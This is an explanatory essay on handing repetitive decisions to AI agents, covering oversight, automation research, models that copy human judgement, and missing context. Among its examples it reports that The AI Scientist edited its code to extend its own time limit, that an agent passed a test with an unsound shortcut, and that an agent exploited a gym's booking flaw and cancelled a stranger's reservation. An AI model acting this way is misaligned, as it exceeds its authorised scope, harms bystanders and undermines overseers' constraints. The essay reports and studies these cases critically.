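# Interfaces that keep human intent and context when machines decide many cases

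## Delegating many decisions to a machine

Much office work consists of repeatedly answering the same kind of question, such as whether to grant a refund, take down a post, release a document or reply to an email. A person can now hand that work to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, by describing what they want in ordinary words. If the model can also plan steps and carry them out with tools such as email, files or payments, engineers call the system an agent. The person stays responsible for the results but no longer sees most of the decisions. How well this works depends on how much of the person's intent and knowledge the machine receives, and on whether anyone can find and fix its mistakes.

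Suppose a shop manager has 10,000 refund requests to settle. At 3 minutes each, they would take her 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks. She gives them to an agent, which finishes within a day and decides 400 of them (4%) wrongly. Each request is a case, meaning one item that needs a decision. Her intent is what she wants to achieve, including the reasons that would settle cases she did not foresee. For example, she might want to keep honest customers without refunding people who wear a coat all winter and then return it. The context of a case is every fact that bears on the right decision, whether or not the machine has it. The manager may know from a phone call that a courier lost a vanload of parcels in March, though no file records it. A constraint is a rule that holds whatever the goal, such as sending refunds only to the card used for the purchase. The scope is the set of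 cases and actions she has authorised. The agent may grant or refuse refunds but may not close a customer's account, even if that would stop a series of dubious claims. Oversight is supervising the machine so that people notice its failures and deal with them.

An error rate of 4% may be no worse than the manager's own at the end of a long day. But she does not know which 400 cases are wrong, and checking every case at her usual pace would take the 500 hours she meant to save.

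### Action and discretion

A machine told to refund £40 on a particular order only has to carry out that step, but one told to settle refund requests fairly must also work out which step is right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes delegating action, the performance of a task, from delegating discretion, the judgement about how to do it. Users of agents delegate both. The model turns a goal into a plan, the tools turn the plan into actions, and errors can enter at either stage. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap.

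Looking at the result is a reasonable way to check an action but a poor way to check discretion, as one of the laboratory's test tasks showed. The researchers gave an agent data on the movement of fruit flies and asked it to compare their speed with a small light on and off. The accepted procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used only the fly with the most labelled data. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's true mean, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. Passi and Singh report only this one case and give no rate, so it cannot show how common such luck is, but it does show that a correct answer is weak evidence of a sound method. Similarly, a refund agent that favours politely worded requests would appear to work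 well as long as the polite customers happened to be the ones with good claims.

A machine that is free to choose its method can also change a constraint it was meant to work within. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments went over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to lengthen the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as the testers would have wanted.

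A misunderstanding that would cause one bad decision in a single case can cause many when a machine decides 10,000, because the machine applies the same reading of its instructions every time the question comes up. Suppose the shop's written policy allows returns "within 30 days", and the staff count from delivery but the agent counts from purchase. If 300 of the requests arrive after the agent's deadline but before the staff's, the agent wrongly refuses all 300, and one misread clause accounts for three quarters of its 400 errors.

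If the manager had misread the clause herself, the customer's reply to her first error might have corrected her. Even if nobody complained for a week, she would have settled only 800 requests by then, about 24 of them under the clause. If she kept repeating the mistake, she could still get all 300 wrong, but it would take her twelve weeks. Her slower pace leaves time for a complaint to arrive before most of the damage is done, whereas the agent finishes before the first customer opens the email.

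The error rate alone doesn't show this. Scattered errors affect customers more or less at random, whereas the 300 refusals all affect people whose parcels came late, perhaps everyone who lives on an island. Once somebody notices the misreading, correcting one sentence can repair all 300 decisions, while scattered errors have to be found one by one. But the misreading is hard to notice. Passi and Singh describe an error in the fly laboratory that closely resembles the misreading of the 30-day clause. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them without allowing for the difference can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error and the graph looks plausible, but each label is on the wrong moment of the fly's movement.

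### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models, with machines that worked where people could not go. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and asked how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined the operator's new role, called supervisory control, as one in which a person interprets what is happening with a computer's aid and sets subgoals, which a computer then tries to reach automatically. The computer runs an inner loop, sensing and adjusting the process many times without human input, while the person watches and changes the instructions in an outer loop.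 Limited bandwidth or a time delay often separates the two loops, which is one reason the person cannot steer every movement.

Sheridan gave the supervisor six jobs: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. A manager who writes her refund instructions and goes home has done the planning and the teaching but leaves the other four jobs undone.

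Some early experiments in the same report bear on how to divide the work. Operators had to find a rewarding path across a computer display on which brighter points carried more reward. People failed to pick out the best paths by eye, though Sheridan and his colleagues had expected them to succeed. Results were also poor when people marked some points and the computer joined them by always taking the most rewarding next step. Results were much better when the person marked a few points that the path should pass through and the computer calculated the best route between each pair. The person's hunches ruled out large regions, and the computer did the exact work on what was left. These were preliminary trials on a very simple problem. Sheridan also considered the next stage, in which the operator reviews the path that the computer calculated as best. The operator may find that it "did not respect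 a constraint" he had expected it to respect. Sheridan's remedy was to repeat the process once or twice, which is easy with one path on one screen.

He also distinguished knowledge from calibration. In his terms, a model that is certain which of sixteen possible states holds has four bits of knowledge, even if it has picked the wrong state. Calibration is whether its beliefs agree with the truth, or with another person's beliefs. He observed that people and machines can act with complete certainty and still be wrong about the world or at odds with our own ideas. In the refund example, the agent can lack context (such as the lost vanload) or misread intent (by counting from purchase), and its confidence does not show whether it has done either.

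*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a framework for deciding how much of a task to automate. It divides the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The ten-level scale, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank, runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the person. The middle levels matter most for the refunds. At level five, the machine proposes a refund and pays it if the manager approves. At level six, she has a limited time to veto the payment, and at level seven, the machine pays and then tells her. She might fully automate the first two stages, so that the machine fetches the order and estimates whether the damage happened in transit, but choose a lower level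 for the decision itself.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing a level of automation by looking first at its effects on the person: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action came second. They chose this order because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Critics have objected that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and the refund case supports their objection. A manager who spends a morning writing clear rules and then lets the machine pay refunds may have more say over the outcome than one who clicks "approve" 10,000 times.

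### What automation leaves to people

The most influential account of that change in people's work is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and often gets little support for them.

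Those tasks are hard, and the operator now has less practice. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a novice when he takes over. By then something has already gone wrong, and the job calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retain what they use and learn from seeing their own decisions succeed or fail. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

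Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She also pointed out that a plant uses a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether it is deciding well. She called this "an impossible task". At best, the operator can check whether the decisions look acceptable.

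Only part of this carries over to refunds. Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and from plants she knew, and ran no experiment for the paper. The dangers of sudden takeover mostly don't apply, because a refund request can wait until morning, whereas a reactor can fail in seconds, and Bainbridge herself noted that people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. The impossible task is also different, because the standard for a refund is the manager's own intent. The manager therefore remains the best judge of any single case but cannot judge 10,000 of them.

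Bainbridge observed that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts more difficult, and this applies almost unchanged when an agent handles the manager's easy requests. If the agent sends her only the 500 requests it cannot settle, she sees only contradictory photographs and quarrels in their third round. In the old pile, one request in twenty was like that, and the rest kept her familiar with ordinary claims. The easy requests also held down her average of 3 minutes per request, so the 500 will take far longer than 25 hours.

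She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She also recommended building systems that fail obviously, because automatic control can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until it can no longer be controlled. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training. Passi and Singh (2026) similarly say that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

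Written procedures do not fill the gap, because they never cover every event, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to training, design and automation, which, like procedures, tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of these measures would work without it. For example, a shop's returns policy works partly because staff make exceptions when a van goes missing, and an agent that applies the policy to the letter would not make them.

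### Approving, watching and setting rules

A person can keep control of delegated work in three basic ways, which differ in when the person uses their judgement. One is to approve each action before it happens. The agent stops and shows an approval prompt, which is a request to accept or refuse one pending action. Nothing happens without the person's consent, but reviewing every action takes time. If the manager spends 10 seconds on each refund, she needs about 28 hours for all of them, and 10 seconds is only one eighteenth of the time she used to spend deciding each one.

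She can instead watch the agent run and stop it if necessary. She then doesn't have to act on any case unless she sees something wrong. The difficulty is speed, because an agent that settles one request per second gets through 180 in the 3 minutes she needs to think properly about one. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they were always in control because the system asks permission before consequential actions and they can interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh, who quote the announcement, object that a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They count intervention as only one of four conditions of effective oversight, along with knowledge, observation and control.

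Or she can set standing rules in advance for a kind of action, such as refunds: pay those under £50, ask about anything larger, and never send money to a different card. She decides once for every case of that kind, so this is the only one of the three options where her work hardly grows with the number of cases. It is also the most prone to the 30-day problem, because a rule covers only what its writer foresaw and the machine still has to interpret it.

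In practice people combine these methods. For example, a standing rule to ask produces an approval prompt. Passi and Singh divide the field into steering before the run, monitoring during it, and auditing afterwards. Steering includes setting rules, monitoring includes both approving and watching, and auditing reconstructs what the agent did. The manager needs the audit as well, because she will usually first hear about the late parcels from an unhappy customer, after the refusals have gone out.

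A delegated decision starts with a person who states an intent, some constraints and a scope. The machine interprets these using whatever context it has, forms a plan, and either acts on a case or refers it to a person. Someone reviews some of the results and overrides the wrong ones. Each correction then has to be applied to the other cases that went wrong for the same reason, and added to the instructions the machine will use for the next batch of cases.

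## How a machine copies one person's judgement

Before an agent can settle 10,000 refunds as the manager would, someone has to turn her judgement into a procedure a machine can run. We can write her decision on a case as J(x, c), where x is what the shop has on record about the request (the order, dates, photographs and customer's message) and c is the context that only she has, such as the phone call about the lost vanload. The machine works from the record alone, so its procedure is f(x). Copying her judgement means building an f that gives the same answers as J on cases she will never look at.

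Even a very good f will sometimes disagree with her. It has no access to c, so it must decide two requests with identical records the same way, even when she knows a reason to pay one and refuse the other. She is also not perfectly consistent. She may refuse a request at five o'clock that she would have paid at ten, and if f disagrees with her about that request, the mistake may be hers.

### Four ways to build the copy

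A written rule states a condition and a result, for example that the shop pays if the item comes back within 30 days of delivery with its tags on. The machine applies the rule to a new request by checking whether the condition holds, so the manager can always see the reason for each decision. Rules fail when their writer has not foreseen how a case will look. A rule that searches messages for "broken" misses the customer who writes that the zip won't close, and wrongly picks out the one who writes that she hasn't broken the seal.

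Labelling examples is less work for the manager. She marks a few hundred old requests "pay" or "refuse" without giving reasons, and a program called a classifier finds which features separate the two groups. It then treats each new request like the labelled requests most similar to it. But any sample contains coincidences. If most of the refused requests happen to be about coats, the classifier may learn to refuse requests about coats, and she would have no reason to suspect it. The classifier also learns little about kinds of request that are rare in the sample.

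A statistical model of the manager also starts from past decisions, but someone first reduces each request to a few numbers that seem to matter, such as the price, the days since delivery and the customer's earlier claims. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the manager's decisions. For a new request, the machine multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The model ignores everything outside the chosen numbers. In its simple form, it also cannot represent how one fact changes the meaning of another, as when a high price makes the manager suspicious of a new customer but not of a regular one.

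With a language model, the manager describes what she wants in ordinary words and may add a few examples. The model has learned language broadly in training, so an instruction to pay for damage in transit covers a soaked parcel or a crushed corner even if she lists neither. But the model uses its own interpretation to decide anything the instruction leaves open, and that interpretation may be broader or narrower than hers. She usually discovers the difference only by looking at the model's decisions.

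### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that a model of a person's judgement can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg took the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a personality questionnaire. Each psychologist saw 11 questionnaire scores for each of 861 patients and placed every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then modelled each psychologist as the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He built these models without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

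When Goldberg compared the ratings with the diagnoses, the psychologists' had an average correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), while the models' averaged 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 models doing better than the psychologist they copied. It mostly held when he rebuilt the models from a tenth of the profiles, about 86 patients, and compared each model with its psychologist on the other 775. The models were more accurate in 72% of those comparisons. That test is close to what the manager is attempting, because she too decides a small share of the cases and leaves the rest to the copy.

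Goldberg's explanation was that a person lacks a machine's reliability. Boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction lead a psychologist to rate the same profile differently on different days, and these random errors can only make the ratings less accurate. Regression picks out the policy that runs through the ratings and drops the scatter around it. It also drops any real insight that a weighted sum cannot express, so whether the exchange pays depends on the size of each. Goldberg worked this out with four quantities:

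- R_e is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis.
- R_s is how well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the psychologist's own ratings.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It measures how sound the psychologist's policy is, apart from how steadily he applies it.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It measures valid insight of a kind that a weighted sum misses.

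The psychologist's accuracy is G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²), and the model's is G·R_e. The model therefore gains G·R_e·(1 − R_s) by being perfectly consistent and loses the term containing C. In Goldberg's data the averages were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. These give a gain of 0.072 and a loss of 0.046. The difference of 0.026 is close to the 0.028 he measured directly. The psychologists did see something in the profiles that the weighted sums missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this insight raised it.

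Another of Goldberg's results supports this explanation. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, the average had a correlation of 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the scatter in the individual ratings, so the model had little left to remove.

Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge bootstrapping (statisticians use the word for something else). One limit of the method is that the model copies the judge's consistent mistakes. Goldberg acknowledged this by quoting an earlier warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information and weight it wrongly, their model will too. Suppose the manager trusts any request that comes with a photograph, though dishonest customers send photographs as often as honest ones. The regression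 largely removes the effect of her tiredness, because that varies from day to day, but her constant trust in photographs becomes part of the weights and affects all 10,000 decisions.

In 1979, Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reported a test which suggested that a model of a judge captures less of that judge than one might hope. For each of five prediction tasks, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan had generated 10,000 models with weights of random size. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried a model that weighted every fact equally. They measured accuracy as the average correlation with the true outcome.

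| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
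| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as those models, and equal weights did better still. So the models did well mainly because they used the right facts and counted each one in the right direction, and the weights taken from the judges added little. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it. He cited a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the separate features they had noted in each biopsy did.

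This applies only partly to refunds. Every task in the table has a right answer that doesn't depend on the judge, such as a diagnosis or a grade, so a model can be more accurate than the person it copies. A refund policy has at most a partial answer of this kind. Whether a customer lied is a fact, but the manager decides how much patience to show a regular customer with a weak claim. On that second kind of question, equal weights would replace her policy with a different one rather than improve on her judgement. The argument about inconsistency still applies, because a consistent copy may be closer to what she would decide on a good day than her own decisions on a bad one.

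The weights also matter more when the aim is to match one person. Dawes noted that two formulas can look different and still largely agree. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated. That is close enough for predicting grades, but two shop managers whose policies correlate at 0.80 would still disagree about many borderline customers.

Bootstrapped models do not always beat the people they copy. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models then beat the officers. The outcome depended on how someone had prepared the ratios, which a person who sees only the finished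 model is unlikely to know.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann did not consider the difference between the groups clearly established. An experienced manager therefore can't count on a copy being more accurate than she is, and the main practical reason to make one is the 500 hours.

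### Rules, labels and prompts compared

The psychologists' experiments needed a researcher to choose the cues and run the regression. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) tested what people can build without such help. The researchers asked 37 participants with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral and filled up with comments. Each participant first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", and the researchers later scored every filter a participant made against that participant's own labels. A shared standard would have been wrong for many of them, because on half of the comments no more than 75% of the participants chose the same label.

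Each participant then used three tools for 15 minutes each, in varying order. In the rule tool, they combined lists of words that a comment had to include or exclude, and the software suggested synonyms and caught odd spellings. In the labelling tool, they marked further comments, which the software selected because its classifier's predictions for them were the least certain. In the prompting tool, they described the comments they wanted to remove, with examples if they wished, and OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview, a model from late 2023, applied the description. The researchers saved each filter every 30 seconds so they could track its progress as well as its final score.

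The main score was F1, which combines precision, the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed, and recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 scores 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.5.

Prompts produced the best filters, with an F1 score 0.105 higher than rules and 0.141 higher than labels. Nearly all of the difference came from recall, which was 0.232 higher than with rules and 0.205 higher than with labels. The precision of prompts did not differ significantly from that of either other method. A participant who wanted to remove threats had to think of every threatening word when writing rules, whereas the language model could recognise a threat from a general description.

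The tools hardly differed in accuracy, meaning the share of all comments on which the filter and its author agreed, so the result is weaker than the F1 scores suggest. If prompts caught more unwanted comments but made about as many mistakes in total, they must also have removed more harmless comments, about one for each extra unwanted comment they caught. Which mistake is worse depends on the person. One participant did not want to end up in an echo chamber and would rather see some crazy comments than lose reasonable ones. Another thought it was worse for a filter to remove too little, since there would always be more posts to read. The manager faces the same choice between paying a dishonest claim and refusing an honest customer, and she may not consider these equally bad.

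Prompts also improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching on average 95% of their best F1 within 5 minutes and 95% of their best recall within 7. Rule writers kept adding words and their rules kept improving, so prompts' lead in F1 shrank from 0.155 at 5 minutes to 0.133 at 10 and 0.105 at 15. The experiment ended too soon to show whether rules would have caught up.

The stall happened partly because participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment, which is easier than making an existing description more exact. When they tried to be exact, they struggled to get the model to distinguish a mild insult from a serious attack, or a threat from a harmless use of the word "shoot". Some of its decisions baffled them. One participant's filter, meant to remove harmful descriptions, removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another participant pasted an unwanted comment straight into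 the prompt, and the filter still let it through.

Participants responded by borrowing from the other methods. Some wrote prompts that were really rules, listing banned words and hoping the model would also catch misspellings of them but nothing else. Others added examples of comments the filter had got wrong, and four of them added more than five examples. When Wang and colleagues asked participants at the end which tool they would want in real life, no tool was significantly more popular than the others.

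The interviews help to explain that split, because each method suited a different kind of preference:

- Labels suited people who knew an unwanted comment when they saw one but could not say what made it unwanted. Participants also found labelling the least demanding and frustrating.
- Rules suited people who wanted to avoid a particular topic or event. One participant would use a short list of words to hide everything about a bombing that had affected them personally.
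- Prompts suited preferences that were general but already clear, such as removing hate speech. They also spared people some unpleasant reading, since participants looked at 53 comments on average with prompts, 127 with rules and 133 with labels.

By this account the manager would need all three. "Only to the card used for the purchase" is a rule, and "pay for damage in transit" is a prompt. She may be able to convey her sense of when a message seems untrue only by labelling examples.

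The exact figures are specific to students working for 15 minutes on one political topic with a model that is now several generations old. A newer model may follow fine distinctions better and so raise the level at which prompts stop improving. It will help less with the other difficulty, that many participants could not put the distinctions into words.

More technical users run into a related problem. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 data scientists and engineers who wrote criteria for a language model to apply when it graded the output of other models. Each did six tasks, and together they ran 131 evaluations, about one and a half per task. To bring the model's grades into line with their own, they made the criteria more specific or more general, or switched to a different grading model. Sometimes they changed their own grades instead, which closes the gap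 between f and J by moving J. That may be a real improvement, since people often work out what they want by looking at cases, but rising agreement alone does not show that the machine has come closer to the person.

Language models also have consistent biases of their own. Ashktorab and colleagues list three that earlier research had found in models used as graders: they may favour an answer because of its position in a pair, rate longer answers higher when they are no better, and favour their own output. If the refund agent also favoured length, customers who write long letters would do better than those who write short ones. Unlike the manager's trust in photographs, this bias would come from the machine, so correcting her own habits would not remove it.

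### Extending a lawyer's judgement to a whole collection

Lawyers had to delegate this kind of judgement long before language models existed. In a large lawsuit, the lawyer who knows which documents matter cannot read hundreds of thousands of pages to find them, so something else has to apply her idea of relevance. For a long time that was a keyword search, a form of written rule.

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the classic test of how well this works. The study used an IBM search system that held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches, and the lawyers read the results and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. The lawyers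 had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

To find what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the collection that were likely to contain more relevant documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that they came from outside the search results. Across the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% for single requests. The two averages give an F1 of about 0.32. The 20% figure is an upper limit because the samples covered only parts of the collection.

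The lawyers believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents because they saw only the search results, and four in five of those were relevant. The searches missed so much because a keyword search works only if the searcher can predict which words will appear in relevant documents but not in irrelevant ones. When the lawyers did the searching themselves, on five requests that Blair and Maron picked at random, their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lawyers could recognise a relevant document when they read it, but they still didn't know which words would find the others.

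In later methods, the lawyer recognises relevant documents instead of describing them. In continuous active learning, she starts with a few relevant documents, which she may find with an ordinary search. A classifier learns from these and ranks the whole collection by how likely each document is to be relevant. She reads the top batch and marks each document relevant or not. The classifier learns from the new labels and ranks the unread documents again. This repeats until new batches contain hardly any relevant documents. Someone then checks a sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones the process has missed.

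The labelling tool that Wang and colleagues built picked the comments its classifier was least sure of, because its only purpose was to train a filter quickly. Continuous active learning picks the documents most likely to be relevant, so the lawyer does useful review from the first batch. This matters because relevant documents are rare. In the lawsuit that Blair and Maron studied, less than 2% of the collection was relevant to most requests, so a lawyer who read 1,000 documents at random would usually find fewer than 20. The machine also decides less than in the refund example. It determines the reading order and, in effect, which documents nobody reads, but the lawyer judges every document that reaches her. It is most likely to miss a relevant document that resembles none of those she has marked, because that document stays near the bottom of the ranking.

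Whether such methods are good enough depends partly on the alternative, and for many years the accepted alternative was to have people read everything. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared this with technology-assisted review, in which software extends human judgements to a larger collection. It used data from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a government-sponsored programme for testing search methods. Two of the participating teams used technology-assisted review and got better results, as measured by recall, precision and F1, than the official assessors could have achieved by reading the whole collection. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, a trade-press summary, recall was similar and the advantage was mostly in precision. It also reports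 that the human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, and that only 4% of the misses were open to argument.

The comparison is based on only two teams, so it shows that an assisted process can beat exhaustive reading, not that any given product will. The junior reviewers whom the machine has to beat are also copying the senior lawyer's judgement, and they apply her idea of relevance with the lapses that Goldberg found in psychologists. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, quotes a 2012 opinion that cited their study, written by Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York. An imperfect review can meet the goal he described, which was higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost in proportion to the value of the case.

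TREC's overview of its exercises from 2008 to 2011, quoted on the blog of the review-software company CloudNine, reported that several assisted efforts reached recall about as high as the available methods could reasonably measure, with people reading only a fraction of the documents. Such a limit is expected when human judgements are the standard, because those judgements also contain mistakes. Past a certain point, a disagreement between the machine and the answer key no longer shows which is wrong.

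A lawyer can now also describe relevance to a language model and have it read every document. The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work better than keywords, since prompts outperformed rules mainly in recall, where the lawyers of 1985 did badly. But the experiment used short comments about gun control, which are very different from a large company's files, and better recall would not correct the lawyers' overconfidence. A lawyer who reads only the documents the model returns can judge its precision, but not its recall until someone reads a sample of the documents it rejected.

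## What the machine does not know

So far, the only context missing from the refund records has been the manager's phone call about a lost vanload of parcels. Other kinds of missing context need different remedies. The manager could add some of it to the agent's instructions in a minute, if she thought of it. Some she thinks of only when she sees a relevant case. The agent can also lose context she gave it.

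### Facts nobody recorded

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a relevant fact missing from a formula in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 0.90. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, and any sensible sociologist drops the equation. The equation may still be sound as a description of professors. But broken legs are so rare that hardly any would appear in the data behind it, so it has no weight for them, and whoever built it had no reason to ask about them.

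The lost vanload is a broken leg in this sense. In an ordinary month, sixty claims of non-delivery from the same few streets would suggest fraud, and an agent might reasonably refuse them. The manager remembers the call and would pay them all. She could have explained this in one sentence of the instructions, but only if she had connected the call with the refunds before the run began. Adding a box for courier accidents to the refund form would cover the next lost van but not a warehouse flood.

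### Reasons, bystanders and permission

A machine may also lack context about what a rule is for, whom an action affects and who has the authority to allow it. All three were at issue in April 2026, when an agent booked fitness classes for Andrew Bird, who works in AI software in Melbourne. Bird was using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's accounts and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

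Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, reported for the BBC that Bird had deleted his blog post about the incident and declined an interview. He did speak to ABC News, the Australian broadcaster that broke the story in August, and the agent's messages quoted from its report are the closest we have to a log.

According to those reports, the agent found and used a flaw that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a full class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent reported that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place and that Bird was now third. Bird told it to reverse this, but it could not. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software checked a user's identity when they made a booking or joined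 a list, but not when they cancelled. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back, and nobody seems to have told them.

Reports disagree about the order of events. Tidy and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) put the cancellation after Bird's question about moving up. The Next Web, citing ABC, says the agent had already made the cancellation while testing what the software would accept. The order affects how much Bird's request is to blame. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature could do, but that is a fair point only if Bird asked before the cancellation. He did not ask the agent to remove anybody in either version. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, described the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve".

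The gym presumably limits advance bookings so that a few organised members cannot take every place for the season, but the agent did not know this reason. Someone who knows it can see that getting round the limit defeats its purpose, even if the software allows it. To an agent without the reason, the limit is only an obstacle to making a booking. Missing reasons can also make a machine too strict. The manager's shop requires returned clothes to have their tags on, because a missing tag suggests that someone has worn them. If a batch of coats left the warehouse without tags, a missing tag would not be a sign of wear and the shop should give a refund, but a machine that knew only the rule would refuse it.

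The person at the top of the list was a bystander, someone the request affected but did not mention. Moving up a queue usually harms no one, because it happens when other people drop out. Here the agent moved Bird up by removing a person who appeared in its data as a string of letters and numbers. Refunds can affect bystanders too. If the shop charges its suppliers for returns, every generous decision takes money from a small business that has no part in the request, and an agent told to keep honest customers happy has no reason to consider that business.

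Bird could authorise the agent to cancel his own bookings, but only the stranger or the gym could authorise it to cancel the stranger's. In the software, both are the same operation with a different user's name. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the general difficulty that people say what they want in ordinary language, while systems grant permission for single operations and the harm appears in the outcome. Permission to cancel reservations sounds harmless in a booking assistant, but it does not specify whose reservations the assistant may cancel. A successful cancellation does not show that anyone authorised it, since software can fail to stop an action that nobody has allowed. In a report on a different incident, quoted in The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI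 found that a model can substitute its own judgement of likely harm for an account holder's permission and act on it.

It is unclear how far missing context explains what happened at the gym. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, that agents can "misconstrue context and then do the wrong thing" and that they act on the understanding they have. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that the agent had pursued its objective in a way its operator did not intend, and he warned against treating every such incident as a case of rogue AI.

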